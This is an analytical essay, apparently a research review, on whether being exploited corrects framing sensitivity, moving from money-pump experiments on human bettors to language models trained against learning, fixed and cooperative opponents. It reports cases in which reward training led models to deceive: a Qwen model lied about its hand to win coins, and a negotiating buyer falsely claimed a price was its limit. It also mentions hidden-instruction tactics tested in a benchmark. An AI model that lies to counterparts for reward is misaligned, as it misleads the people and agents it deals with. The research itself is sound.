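The sums at stake may have been too small to matter. Harrison, an economist, calculated in 1994 that inconsistent answers in such an experiment cost subjects an average of only about 0.6 cents per decision. Braga objects that Harrison's method probably measures only part of the cost, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a subject. Braga also suspects that subjects don't notice the cost. If so, raising it would achieve little unless they also saw the result of each mistake.

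Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's 1985 experiment, which Braga also describes, showed subjects their mistakes by making them lose money. If a subject chose the P bet but priced it at $3 and the $ bet at $5, the experimenter sold him the $ bet for $5, exchanged it for the P bet, and bought that back for $3. This left him $2 poorer and with neither bet. Subjects went through one such cycle for every reversal, then repeated the whole experiment. Their reversals fell from an average of 2.42 per person to 1.60, compared with a fall from 1.89 to 1.68 in a group that nobody exploited.

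Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reduced the experiment to the money pump alone. Each of 83 subjects saw three pairs of bets in turn, said which bet in the pair they preferred, and named a fair price for each. They knew they would have to make any trade that followed from their answers. If the answers were inconsistent, the experimenter took their money and asked about the same pair again, until the answers agreed. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds. The table, from Braga's account, shows how many people reversed when they first saw each pair.

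| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already exploited on an earlier pair | – | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| People not yet exploited | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |

On the second pair, the two groups reversed at similar rates, 17% and 20%. But everyone in the exploited group had just reversed, so without the loss we would expect them to reverse more often than the others. On the third pair, 2.5% of the exploited group reversed, against 14% of those who had never lost anything. The losses seem to have reduced reversals, and the effect lasted for at least the next few questions.

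Chu and Chu's experiment met the conditions for a strong correction almost perfectly, since the experimenter spotted every inconsistency, punished it at once and repeated the question. The inconsistency was also very easy to correct. Braga points out that the subjects had no chance of playing any of the bets, so their real preferences between them didn't matter. They only had to state prices in the same order as their choices, which they could do without deciding what either bet was worth to them.

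Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that subjects exposed to market-like discipline also stopped reversing their preferences outside the market, where nobody would punish them for it. This included hypothetical choices in which the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did so by lowering the prices they put on bets, and Loomes and colleagues report that they mainly lowered the price of the $ bet.

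This is better evidence for Direction than Chu and Chu's result, because a subject who had only learned a trick for one pair of bets would have had no reason to apply it to bears. Lowering the price of the $ bet is also a sensible correction, because Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in 1990 that about two thirds of the reversals they could diagnose came from people overpricing the $ bet relative to their own choices.

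However, the change spread beyond the inconsistency. Cherry and Shogren reported in 2007 that subjects who had been through a money pump also tended to put lower values on other low-probability lotteries, even with no second bet for comparison. Perhaps they had learned that they were overpricing all such lotteries, or perhaps they had become warier of long shots in general, much as the coin-playing agent with shared parameters became less inclined to show heads under a frame that nobody had attacked. We can't tell which from the prices alone. The same study found that teaching people about money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects, so the loss itself may not have been necessary. Part of what a loss does is give a person information, which they can apply elsewhere if they understand it.

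The correction is weaker in ordinary markets, where nobody runs a money pump on each customer. Loomes and colleagues use the term market discipline for a process in which people correct only the errors that have cost them something. Suppose a buyer bids $6 for a mug that is worth $4 to her, in an auction where the price depends on other people's bids. If the price is $5, she pays more than the mug is worth to her and should bid less next time. If the price is $3 she gets a bargain, and if it is $7 she buys nothing, so in both cases she learns nothing about her mistake.

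Some reversals fade in repeated auctions. Braga reports that in a 1996 auction experiment by Cox and Grether, the proportion of people choosing the P bet who priced the $ bet higher fell from 75% to 28% over five rounds. But the proportion of people choosing the $ bet who priced the P bet higher rose from 8% to 33%. Loomes and colleagues explain this pattern by bidders' tendency to move towards the last market price, which has little to do with consistency. That price is usually lower than most people's asking prices in such auctions, and it pulls down the price of the $ bet most because asking prices for it vary most. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to control for this effect, the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decrease.

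## Language models trained against learning opponents

The experimenters who exploited inconsistent bettors did the same thing every time, but a language model that trains against another learning model, often a copy of itself, faces an opponent that changes along with it. Several groups have trained language models this way since 2025. They mainly aimed to improve cooperation or reasoning and paid little attention to wording, but their results are still relevant to the exploitation argument.

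### Greed under neutral labels

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three repeated games. In each game, a player gains by being selfish, but both players do worse if both are selfish.

The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt doesn't name the game and calls the two actions A and B, since the usual names probably appeared in the models' training text. If both players choose A, they get 3 points each, and if both choose B, they get 1 each. If they differ, the player who chose B gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

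In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both players can see all the values. They both, at the same time, ask for a number of each item, and if their requests for an item add up to more than 10, they share it in proportion to what they asked for. Suppose books are worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, hats are the reverse, and balls are worth 1 to both. A player who shares asks for all of the item they value more, none of the one the other player values more, and half the balls. The table shows Alice's points first, rounded.

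| | Bob shares | Bob asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice shares** | 105, 105 | 53, 112 |
| **Alice asks for everything** | 112, 53 | 60, 60 |

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide 10 coins, and each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before both ask for coins. Their combined score is highest if they tell the truth about their hands and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins.

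The models played ten-round games against copies of themselves and were trained with policy gradients to earn more points. Every model ended with selfish-play payoffs in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' payoffs started higher and gradually fell. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before their payoffs fell, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy without first doing better. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for the maximum of every item, including items they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

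### Whether uniform greed is invariance

An agent that is greedy under every wording would be frame-invariant by definition. But Piche and colleagues used only one wording per game, so their results can't show whether the agents would be greedy under other wordings.

At least two policies fit the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent might have learned to choose whichever action gives it more points regardless of what the other player does, or it might have learned to write "B". Both policies get the same reward in training because B is always the selfish action. If we swapped the letters, the first agent would switch to "A". The second would keep writing "B", which would now mean cooperating, and would get 0 points a round against a selfish player instead of 1.

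Split No-Comm need not teach agents to read the payoffs, even though the values change from round to round. In any single round, asking for everything is the best reply whatever the values are, since a larger request never brings a smaller share. An agent can therefore play the greedy strategy perfectly while ignoring the numbers, but its frame-invariance would be as unhelpful as GPT-3.5's.

Testing the trained agents on the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating has the higher payoff, would help separate the possibilities. I suspect many of them would fail, because nothing in their training rewarded them for passing this test.

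Uniform greed protects an agent from some framing. Friendly stories raised cooperation in the untrained models, but an opponent can't use one to get cooperation from an agent that never cooperates. In the example above, though, the greedy agent earns 45 fewer points a round than it would under mutual sharing.

### Learning to mislead, and learning to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on Trust-and-Split against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI that did not learn during the experiment. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model started earning more than GPT-5 nano, and the gap kept widening. The Qwen model sometimes misstated which hand beats which, claimed to have the winning hand, and proposed a split that favoured itself, which GPT-5 nano accepted.

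The false claim didn't change the payoffs, and GPT-5 nano can presumably recall that paper beats rock, so it had the information it needed to reject the claim. The message was a lie rather than a different description of the same facts, so this isn't quite framing. But it supports the Opportunity premise, since reward alone led a small model to find words that worked. According to the abstract, trained agents can exploit "even advanced closed-source models", but the evidence is a single run against one small model set to low reasoning effort. The experiment also doesn't show whether losing would have taught GPT-5 nano to check such claims.

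To get cooperation without this vulnerability, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method. Opponent shaping trains an agent to take account of how its choices affect what the other player learns. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes a choice more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the other player's advantage multiplied by the total of the agent's own earlier advantages.

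Suppose a choice has an advantage of −2 for the agent and +3 for the other player. Leaving out discounting and a constant, the choice scores −2 + 3 × 2 = 4 if the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, and it becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, it scores −2 + 3 × (−2) = −8 and becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to help a partner when the game has gone well for the agent and to stop helping when it has gone badly. In half of the games, the agent played against stored earlier versions of itself, so it did not train against only one kind of opponent.

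In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a player who always defected. In Split No-Comm, they reached about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation, though a single greedy request could make them greedy for the rest of the game. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated in six of eight runs.

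Piche and colleagues then held those six agents fixed and trained new agents to beat them. The new agents learned to cooperate because cooperation earned the highest reward. This is good evidence that successful agents are hard to exploit, but it does not cover the two runs that failed. Agents trained to maximise the players' combined reward cooperated perfectly with each other, but greedy agents exploited them as much as possible.

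The Advantage Alignment agents can't ignore messages in Trust-and-Split, because they need to know whose hand wins. Piche and colleagues say these agents coped with different ways of describing the hands. That would be the kind of frame-invariance we want, in which an agent uses the information and ignores the phrasing. However, the researchers base this claim on informal conversations with the trained agents and give no numbers.

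### Letters that decide who wins

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used shaping to exploit a learning opponent. They trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to play repeated games by writing a single letter per round. An ordinary learner updates after each 20-round episode to raise its own payoff. The shaper plays five episodes against an ordinary learner, sees a running tally of outcomes, and updates only at the end, to raise its total over all five. It can therefore learn to benefit from what its opponent learns between episodes. The table gives average points per round.

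| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 4 points for defecting on a cooperator, who gets 0, and 1 point if both defect. The learner facing the shaper therefore cooperated with a defector almost every round, though defecting would have earned it 1 point instead of 0. It kept training throughout, but the training didn't correct this, probably because a learner that nearly always cooperates rarely tries anything else. Extreme habits were slow to change in the coin example for the same reason.

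In matching pennies, the shaper won nearly every round. Averaged over the runs, heads-heads and tails-tails came up about equally often, so the learner played heads about half the time and still lost. Either its next move was predictable from earlier rounds, or it stuck to heads in some runs and tails in others.

Training against an opponent that exploited it did not stop the agent from being exploited. A learner that loses all the time may still learn the wrong thing if the opponent controls what it experiences.

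Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiments with two variations of the prompt that kept the payoffs the same. One put the payoffs in a table, and the other listed the actions in reverse order. The shaper still won with both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned 3.50 points a round with the table and 3.99 with the order reversed.

At the start of training, however, the reversed order led both models to cooperate, swerve or show heads (depending on the game) in about 99% of first rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, some runs kept doing this because the models never tried the alternative. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to add a temporary bonus for less predictable choices to get training moving, and even then one Chicken run ended with both players always swerving. So an irrelevant change of order could determine whether training changed the models' behaviour at all.

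The letters used to name the two actions mattered too. Garcia Segura and colleagues checked all 325 pairs of capital letters to find opponents with different starting habits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an untrained model had a 68% chance of cooperating in the first round when the actions were N and Y, and a 12% chance when they were I and X.

In one Chicken experiment, the letters used to label the actions affected which player scored higher after training. Two ordinary learners played each other, and one of them also saw a tally of past outcomes. When both players' actions were labeled S and G, the player with the tally averaged 2.60 points and the other 1.38. When the other player's actions were labeled N and M instead, the player with the tally got 1 point and the other got 3 in all five runs. Garcia Segura and colleagues concluded that the players' starting habits, not the tally, had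 produced the first result.

Training gave the models no incentive to change this. In Chicken, a player who always swerves against a player who always goes straight gets 1 point. If he goes straight as well, he gets −5. Swerving is his best reply, so his gradient doesn't push him away from it, even though he would have earned 3 with a different pair of letters. Framing sensitivity can determine which equilibrium the players reach, and training then keeps them there. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, ordinary training should push the models towards defection wherever they start, provided that they sometimes try it.

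The prompt experiments trained and tested each model on the same wording of the prompt. The similar payoffs therefore show that the shaping method works under several wordings, but not that a model trained under one wording would play the same way under another.

### Self-play that improves and self-play that stalls

The exploitation argument should work best in zero-sum games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, then tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had not trained on those subjects.

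This matters for the Direction premise because, if self-play teaches a model to work out what each option is worth, the skill should carry over to new wordings of a game. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for kinds of reasoning in the models' answers. Late in training, the models reasoned case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but 28% of mathematics solutions, perhaps because fewer of those problems call for it.

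How well skills transferred depended on the training game. The three specialists, each trained on one game, played one another at a dice game that none had seen. The poker specialist won about 92% of its games and the negotiation specialist about 1%. A model trained on all three games averaged a 59.5% win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, across six games, compared with 57.6% for an instruction-tuned model. In the negotiation game, where wording probably matters most, the instruction-tuned model won 46% of games and the model trained on all three won 33%. None of these tests used a reworded version of a training game.

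Self-play can also make reasoning worse. In Liu and colleagues' initial runs, the models stopped writing out their reasoning early in training, and their answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Keeping a separate average reward for each player's role fixed this. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning is unlikely to restate a problem in neutral terms before answering, so this collapse could prevent the correction that the exploitation argument predicts.

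*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports another failure in games with free conversation. While a model was training against itself at negotiation, its reward and game length rose normally, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. The matches had begun to end the same way almost every time.

This happens because training compares each result with the average for that role. If a player always loses, the average and the latest result are both −1, so the difference is 0 and the player learns nothing from losing. The same would happen if an opponent found a wording that always worked and the agent never happened to try a reply that avoided the loss. The Cost premise would then be true in its strongest form, but Transmission would fail completely.

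Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of results. When the two agree and the results show little variety, training sets a higher standard for the common result and a lower one for rare results, which pushes the model to try something else. Against three commercial models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model won an average of 32% of negotiation games with this remedy, up from 17% with Liu and colleagues' method. In a game where each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word, its win rate rose from 46% to 57%. On a harder version of the negotiation game with random values, the improved model won only 15% of games, so it seems to have learned more about one version of the game than about negotiation in general.

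Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, proved that one way of setting up self-play gives no strategic signal. If the same answer is scored as both players in a zero-sum game, and both scores go into the same average, a score of +0.3 in one role comes with −0.3 in the other, so the two updates cancel.

Even successful self-play can leave weaknesses that the agent's own copies never exploit. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, is stronger than any human, yet researchers trained opponents that lost to amateurs but beat KataGo in more than nine games out of ten. Later defences, including further training against such opponents, stopped the known attacks, but none held against newly trained opponents.

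Results from security training are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that models trained against an attacker that was also learning became more robust on held-out tests than models trained against fixed attackers. It's reasonable to expect something similar for framing, but the Go case suggests that we should test with an opponent trained specifically to find any remaining framing sensitivity.

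### The missing before-and-after test

No published study seems to have measured a language model's sensitivity to framing both before and after competitive training. The closest is probably the main experiment by Nie and colleagues, which didn't use an opponent.

Researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, zero-sum games as bare tables of numbers and asked for both players' strategies. The untrained model played named textbook games perfectly. On unnamed random tables, it succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. It succeeded if the best of its four answers came within 0.10 of being unexploitable, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had apparently memorised the famous games, much like the Llama model that defected only when it recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison doesn't isolate framing, though, because the random tables were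 also different games from the textbook ones.

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on new random games with two or three actions, using two methods. The first showed it the correct answers. The second gave it a reward that fell as the exploitability of its two strategies rose. Success on five-action games rose to 61% with the first method and 37% with the second, though results from the second varied widely between runs (58%, 40% and 14%).

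The trained models' answers also changed little when Nie and colleagues reordered the actions, with an error below 0.06, or when they rescaled the payoffs or added a constant to them. Reordering is payoff-irrelevant even on the strictest definition, so the reordering result is evidence of frame-invariance after training.

But the reward for avoiding exploitation may not explain this result, because the model trained on correct answers met the same standard without it. Both methods used a new random table at every step. If the best action is equally likely to be in any row, preferring the first row gives no advantage, and the model does better by reading the numbers. For Piche and colleagues' agents, by contrast, B was the selfish action in every Prisoner's Dilemma game they played.

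If frame-invariance comes from training on varied frames, competition would produce it only as far as opponents supply those frames, and a designer could supply them directly. *GIFT* (2026), for example, trains models on classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, using several prompt templates with different wording.

A convincing experiment would therefore need three groups that start from the same model. One would train against learning opponents who choose the wording, one against learning opponents with the wording fixed, and one on randomly varied wording with no opponent. Researchers would test all three before and after training, on wordings absent from the training and on games that don't reward greed. Suitable wordings already exist. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, describes the same payoffs in the usual terms of cooperating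 and defecting, in moral terms, and in terms of risk. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' robustness score could summarize the models' choices in a single number, but the test would also need to check that a high score didn't come from playing one action everywhere.

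## Training against fixed opponents

Many researchers who train models to play games or negotiate keep the opponent fixed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) lists a changing opponent among the difficulties of such training. An opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment, so the game becomes a single-agent problem. Each action in each situation then has a fixed average reward, and training looks for the actions with the highest.

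In matching pennies, suppose a fixed opponent shows heads with probability q under some frame. Showing tails earns the agent 2q − 1 coins a round on average, and showing heads earns 1 − 2q. If q is above 0.5, the agent should always show tails under that frame. It has no reason to play 50/50 for safety, because this opponent will never exploit a predictable pattern.

The opponent's habits also determine whether the agent gains by responding to the frame. The earlier comparison between an opponent who sees the frame and one who doesn't holds with the roles reversed. An agent that plays its best reply to each frame never wins less than one that plays the same way under all of them, and it wins more if the opponent favours heads under some frames and tails under others.

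### Four opponents in matching pennies

The agent from the earlier example initially shows heads 80% of the time under frame A and 40% under frame B, with a separate parameter for each frame. The table shows how it plays after long training against each of four fixed opponents. The two frames are equally likely, except against the last opponent, who picks the frame. The final column gives the agent's average loss to a new opponent who knows its habits and can choose the frame.

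| Fixed opponent | Heads under A after training | Heads under B after training | Average win in training | Loss to a new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 50/50 | about 80% | about 40% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always shows heads | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Shows heads under A, tails under B | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks A and shows heads | 0% | 40% | 1 | 1 |

The opponent who plays 50/50 gives training nothing to correct, so the agent stays framing-sensitive, apart from random drift.

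Against the opponent who always shows heads, the agent learns to show tails under both frames. The trained agent is frame-invariant, but a new opponent who always shows tails takes 1 coin from it every round. Before training, an opponent could take at most 0.6 coins per round on average.

When the opponent could see the frame but not choose it, he did best against the original agent by showing heads under A and tails under B. An agent trained against an opponent who always plays this way at first changes as the exploitation argument predicts. Its chance of heads falls under A and rises under B until both reach about 64%, where it is frame-invariant and breaks even. A learning opponent would change his play at this point, but the fixed one doesn't, so the agent keeps changing until it is as framing-sensitive as it can be, always showing tails under A and heads under B. It then wins 1 coin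 a round, whereas every frame-invariant policy earns 0 because its wins under one frame are cancelled by its losses under the other.

The opponent who always picks frame A and shows heads manipulates the agent in only one way. The agent learns to beat this opponent, going from losing 0.6 coins a round under frame A to winning 1. But frame B never comes up, so the agent's play under B doesn't change. If there were a third frame under which the agent showed heads 90% of the time, training wouldn't fix that weakness either, and a new opponent could use it to win 0.8 coins a round.

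In other games, training against almost any fixed opponent is enough to remove framing sensitivity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to every opponent under every frame, so an agent that sees enough frames will learn to defect under all of them. Matching pennies is harder because the only safe policy is to mix the two actions, and against a fixed opponent, mixing never scores higher than the better of the two actions.

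### The price of a best reply

Poker researchers encountered this problem long before anyone trained language models to negotiate. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes 2007 work by Johanson and colleagues on strategies designed to beat one particular opponent. These strategies exploited that opponent very well but did poorly against others.

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows its known habits with some probability w and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) explains that setting w to 1 gives the pure best reply, which other strategies may be able to exploit.

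Suppose an agent playing matching pennies wins a point when the coins differ and loses one when they match, and its opponent usually shows heads 70% of the time. Let s be the agent's lean towards tails, from 0 for 50/50 play to 1 for always showing tails, and let w be the probability it assigns to the opponent following this habit. The agent wins 0.4s points per round on average if the opponent does so, and loses s if the opponent always shows tails instead. Its expected gain is therefore at least (1.4w − 1) × s, so to protect against the worst case it should play 50/50 unless w is above about 71%. Training against a fixed opponent amounts to assuming that w is 1.

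Poker allows more strategies between the extremes. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) measured the trade-off against simulated players with different weaknesses. Against one who called far too many bets, a restricted reply kept 46% of the best reply's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. The most exploitable strategy in the comparison was the full best reply to the mildest opponent. Its exploitability was 3.01, while the researchers limited their own method to 0.15. Matching pennies shows how the best reply to a mild opponent can be so exploitable. If a fixed opponent shows heads 51% of the time, the best reply is to show tails every time, which wins 0.02 coins a round on average but could lose 1 a round to an opponent who adapts.

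Language models also learn the habits of fixed opponents. In the SPIRAL experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as well as against itself. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% early in training to 62.5% near the end, but its scores on other tasks improved less than with self-play. They concluded that it had learned to exploit static patterns. The smaller improvement on other tasks is stronger evidence for this than the win rate, which would also rise if the model got better at the games. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random.

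### A buyer trained against one seller

The most relevant experiment with language models comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer to bargain over Amazon products. The seller was a copy of the original model and stayed fixed throughout training. Whenever the seller was about to accept a price below the seller's cost, the training software stepped in, so the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes.

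The buyer knows its budget and the seller knows its cost, but neither knows the other's figure. They have six rounds to agree on a price. If they do, the buyer's reward is:

(budget − price) / |budget − cost|

The reward is 0 if the buyer and seller don't agree and −1 if the buyer bids more than its budget or breaks the format. In one example, the product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered its whole $56, which the seller accepted, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10 and went up to $25 and then $30, which it falsely called the most it could pay. The seller accepted, and the reward was about 0.79.

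Liu, Chen and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 new products, against the ordinary seller and three sellers it had not faced before. The three new sellers were the same model as the ordinary one, with an extra paragraph in their instructions. One was told to act desperate and beg for a better deal at every turn, another to use insults and threats, and the third to be stubborn and "refuse almost every offer". The table gives the average reward, with the share of negotiations that ended in a deal in brackets. GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, ran with high reasoning effort and was the best of the untrained rivals.

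| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 (92%) | 0.013 (73%) | 0.402 (92%) |
| Begging | 0.695 (77%) | −0.017 (59%) | 0.380 (89%) |
| Insulting | 0.499 (73%) | −0.158 (35%) | 0.126 or 0.227 (64%) |
| Unyielding | 0.117 (40%) | −0.369 (1%) | −0.001 or 0.026 (7%) |

Two of GPT-5.4's rewards have two values because the main text and the appendix disagree. The trained buyer comes out ahead with either.

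The trained buyer earned the most from every seller, and Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that it is robust to manipulation. But it also earned far more than the others from the ordinary seller, who wasn't manipulative. Framing sensitivity depends on how much the result changes when the seller's manner changes. Begging lowered the trained buyer's reward by 9% and GPT-5.4's by only 5%. Insults lowered the trained buyer's reward by 35%, and GPT-5.4's by 69% according to the main text or 44% according to the appendix. So the trained buyer was clearly a better bargainer, but the evidence that training made it steadier than the best untrained model is mixed.

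### Wording and concessions

These falls in reward aren't a clean measure of framing sensitivity, because the extra instructions may change the prices a seller accepts as well as its wording. The unyielding seller's instructions do so explicitly. A seller told to beg for a better deal at every turn might hold out longer, or it might act so desperate that it accepts any offer.

In the cologne example, a buyer earns 0.79 if it gets the price down to $30, but at most 0.18 from a seller that won't go below $50. A buyer that ignored tone completely would still earn less from the second seller. The payoffs are the same but the opponent's policy is different, so even a perfectly frame-invariant agent's results should change.

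The trained buyer gained roughly 0.83 per deal with the ordinary seller and 0.91 with the begging one, estimated by dividing its reward by the share of deals. It made fewer deals with the begging seller but on better terms, perhaps because the deals that fell through were the ones in which the seller held out. This suggests that the pleas did not move the buyer to pity, since we would expect pity to make it pay more. GPT-5.4's gain per deal hardly changed.

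Bids above the budget are better evidence, because such a bid is a mistake however little the seller concedes. The untrained model overbid in 10% of negotiations with the ordinary seller, 19% with the insulting one and 37% with the unyielding one. After training, the rates were 0.1%, 0.2% and 1.2%. Training had penalized overbidding, and the trained buyer rarely overbid even under kinds of pressure that were absent from training. But this rule is simple to follow because the prompt states the budget, and GPT-5.4 never overbid against any of these sellers without this training.

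An experimenter can separate the effect of wording from that of concessions by scripting the seller's prices. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, used this approach in a benchmark where a model negotiates for a user, for example over a refund. The other party starts from a set offer and closes a fixed fraction of the gap to its limit after each refusal. Four of the other party's tactics differ from a cooperative opponent's only in wording. A negotiation counts as a success if the model reaches the right outcome without breaching its duties to the user, such as keeping the user's limit secret.

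| Tactic | What changes | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | Wording | 0 |
| Invented legal or policy limit | Wording | +1 |
| Pretext for private information | Wording | −3 |
| Instructions hidden in the message | Wording | −12 |
| Very low offers, slow concessions | Prices | −7 |
| Stonewalling | Prices and other concessions | −9 |

The figures are averages over 17 open models, whose success rate against the cooperative opponent was 38%. False urgency and invented limits had almost no effect, but tougher terms hurt the models' results substantially. The tactics tested don't include insults or begging, so the results can't explain why the trained buyer earned less from hostile sellers, but they make it plausible that much of the loss came from smaller concessions. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a model both before and after training it against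 a fixed opponent.

### Attention to reward or a hard style

The trained buyer's results fit two explanations. It may have learned to consider only the price and ignore the seller's pleas and insults. Or it may have learned a hard bargaining style, with low opening bids and few concessions, that happens to work on sellers who beg or shout. In the second case, it would resist manipulation without distinguishing it from honest information.

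The course of training suggests that style was at least a large part of it. The buyer first learned to open with lower bids, for a while so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised its opening bids a little, and later lowered them again while still reaching a deal in about 90% of negotiations. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last stage to growing skill in persuasion, but the buyer could also have learned how far this particular seller would come down.

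The trained buyer's approach transfers to a stronger seller that it had never faced. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the buyer earned 0.408, more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as the buyer, but it closed 75% of deals, compared with GPT-5.4's 91%.

A language model can learn to hold firm without facing an opponent in training. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, had one model ask another for money from a $100 fund that the second was instructed to keep. They trained a small model to imitate 842 replies by two models that had given nothing away in these games, with no reward for keeping the money. The share of the fund it gave away fell from 95% to 1%, and it refused every request in 98% of games.

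Hostile or pleading opponents rarely expose a habit of always holding firm, because refusing them is usually right. Suppose the cologne really cost the seller $50 and he pleads, truthfully, that he can't go lower. A buyer with a budget of $56 should offer, say, $52, for a reward of 0.67. A buyer that holds out at $30 gets nothing. A buyer that had learned to weigh the seller's claims against the price would do better here than one that had learned only to bargain hard.

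*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) offers some evidence that training can teach models more than stubbornness. After small models were trained in several negotiation games, the most consistent change in their strategy was that they became more selective about what they conceded. In a game about dividing items, the untrained model often gave away too much once the other side rejected its first proposal. To do well, a model has to protect the items it values most and concede the others, which requires attention to the payoffs.

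Training against a fixed opponent doesn't always make a model tougher, either. Bergemann and colleagues first trained models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled their share of the gains from trade but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed commercial model then produced more deals on worse terms. They trace this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances. An agent trained with such a reward might become easier to pressure into a deal. They recommend penalties for accepting a loss and a more varied set of training opponents.

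### Sets of fixed opponents

Later papers use the trained buyer as a fixed opponent. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trains a seller against a version of this buyer saved at iteration 60. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tests a trained seller against a mixture of versions from iterations 50, 60 and 70, with a wider range of budgets and five buyers at a time instead of three. This is a reasonable check that the seller hasn't just memorised one buyer. But all three versions come from one training run, and none is instructed to manipulate the seller.

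Training each side in turn against a frozen copy of the other can lead to cycles, much as training both at the same time does. In matching pennies, each agent in the series plays only heads or only tails, beats the opponent it trained against, and loses every round to the next agent.

A mixture of fixed opponents avoids the circle but may still fail to teach 50/50 play. Suppose half the opponents pick frame A and show heads, and the other half pick frame B and show tails. Each exploits a weakness of the original agent. Together they are equivalent to the fixed opponent in the table who shows heads under A and tails under B, so they teach the agent to be as framing-sensitive as possible.

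Adding more fixed opponents doesn't help an agent that can't tell them apart. To such an agent, any mixture of them is equivalent to a single fixed opponent with some average chance of heads under each frame. If that chance isn't exactly half, the best reply is always to show the same face under that frame. If it is exactly half, every policy does equally well. 50/50 play can do better than the alternatives only against an opponent who reacts to the agent's habits.

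## Training with cooperative partners

Cooperative partners have no use for harmful frames, and training with them can make an agent more sensitive to presentation instead of less.

### Ten boxes and one prize

Suppose two players each choose one of ten boxes without talking, and each wins 1 coin if they choose the same one. The payoffs treat all the boxes alike, but the instructions show one in red. If both players choose the red box, each wins 1 coin every time. If both ignore every label, they can only choose at random, so they match one time in ten and each wins 0.1 coins on average.

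With no messages and no shared history, two players can beat a match rate of 0.1 only by using some feature of the presentation that doesn't affect payoffs, such as the colour or the order of the list. Always choosing the first box relies on the order. If each player sees the boxes in a separately shuffled order, two players who follow this rule match only one time in ten.

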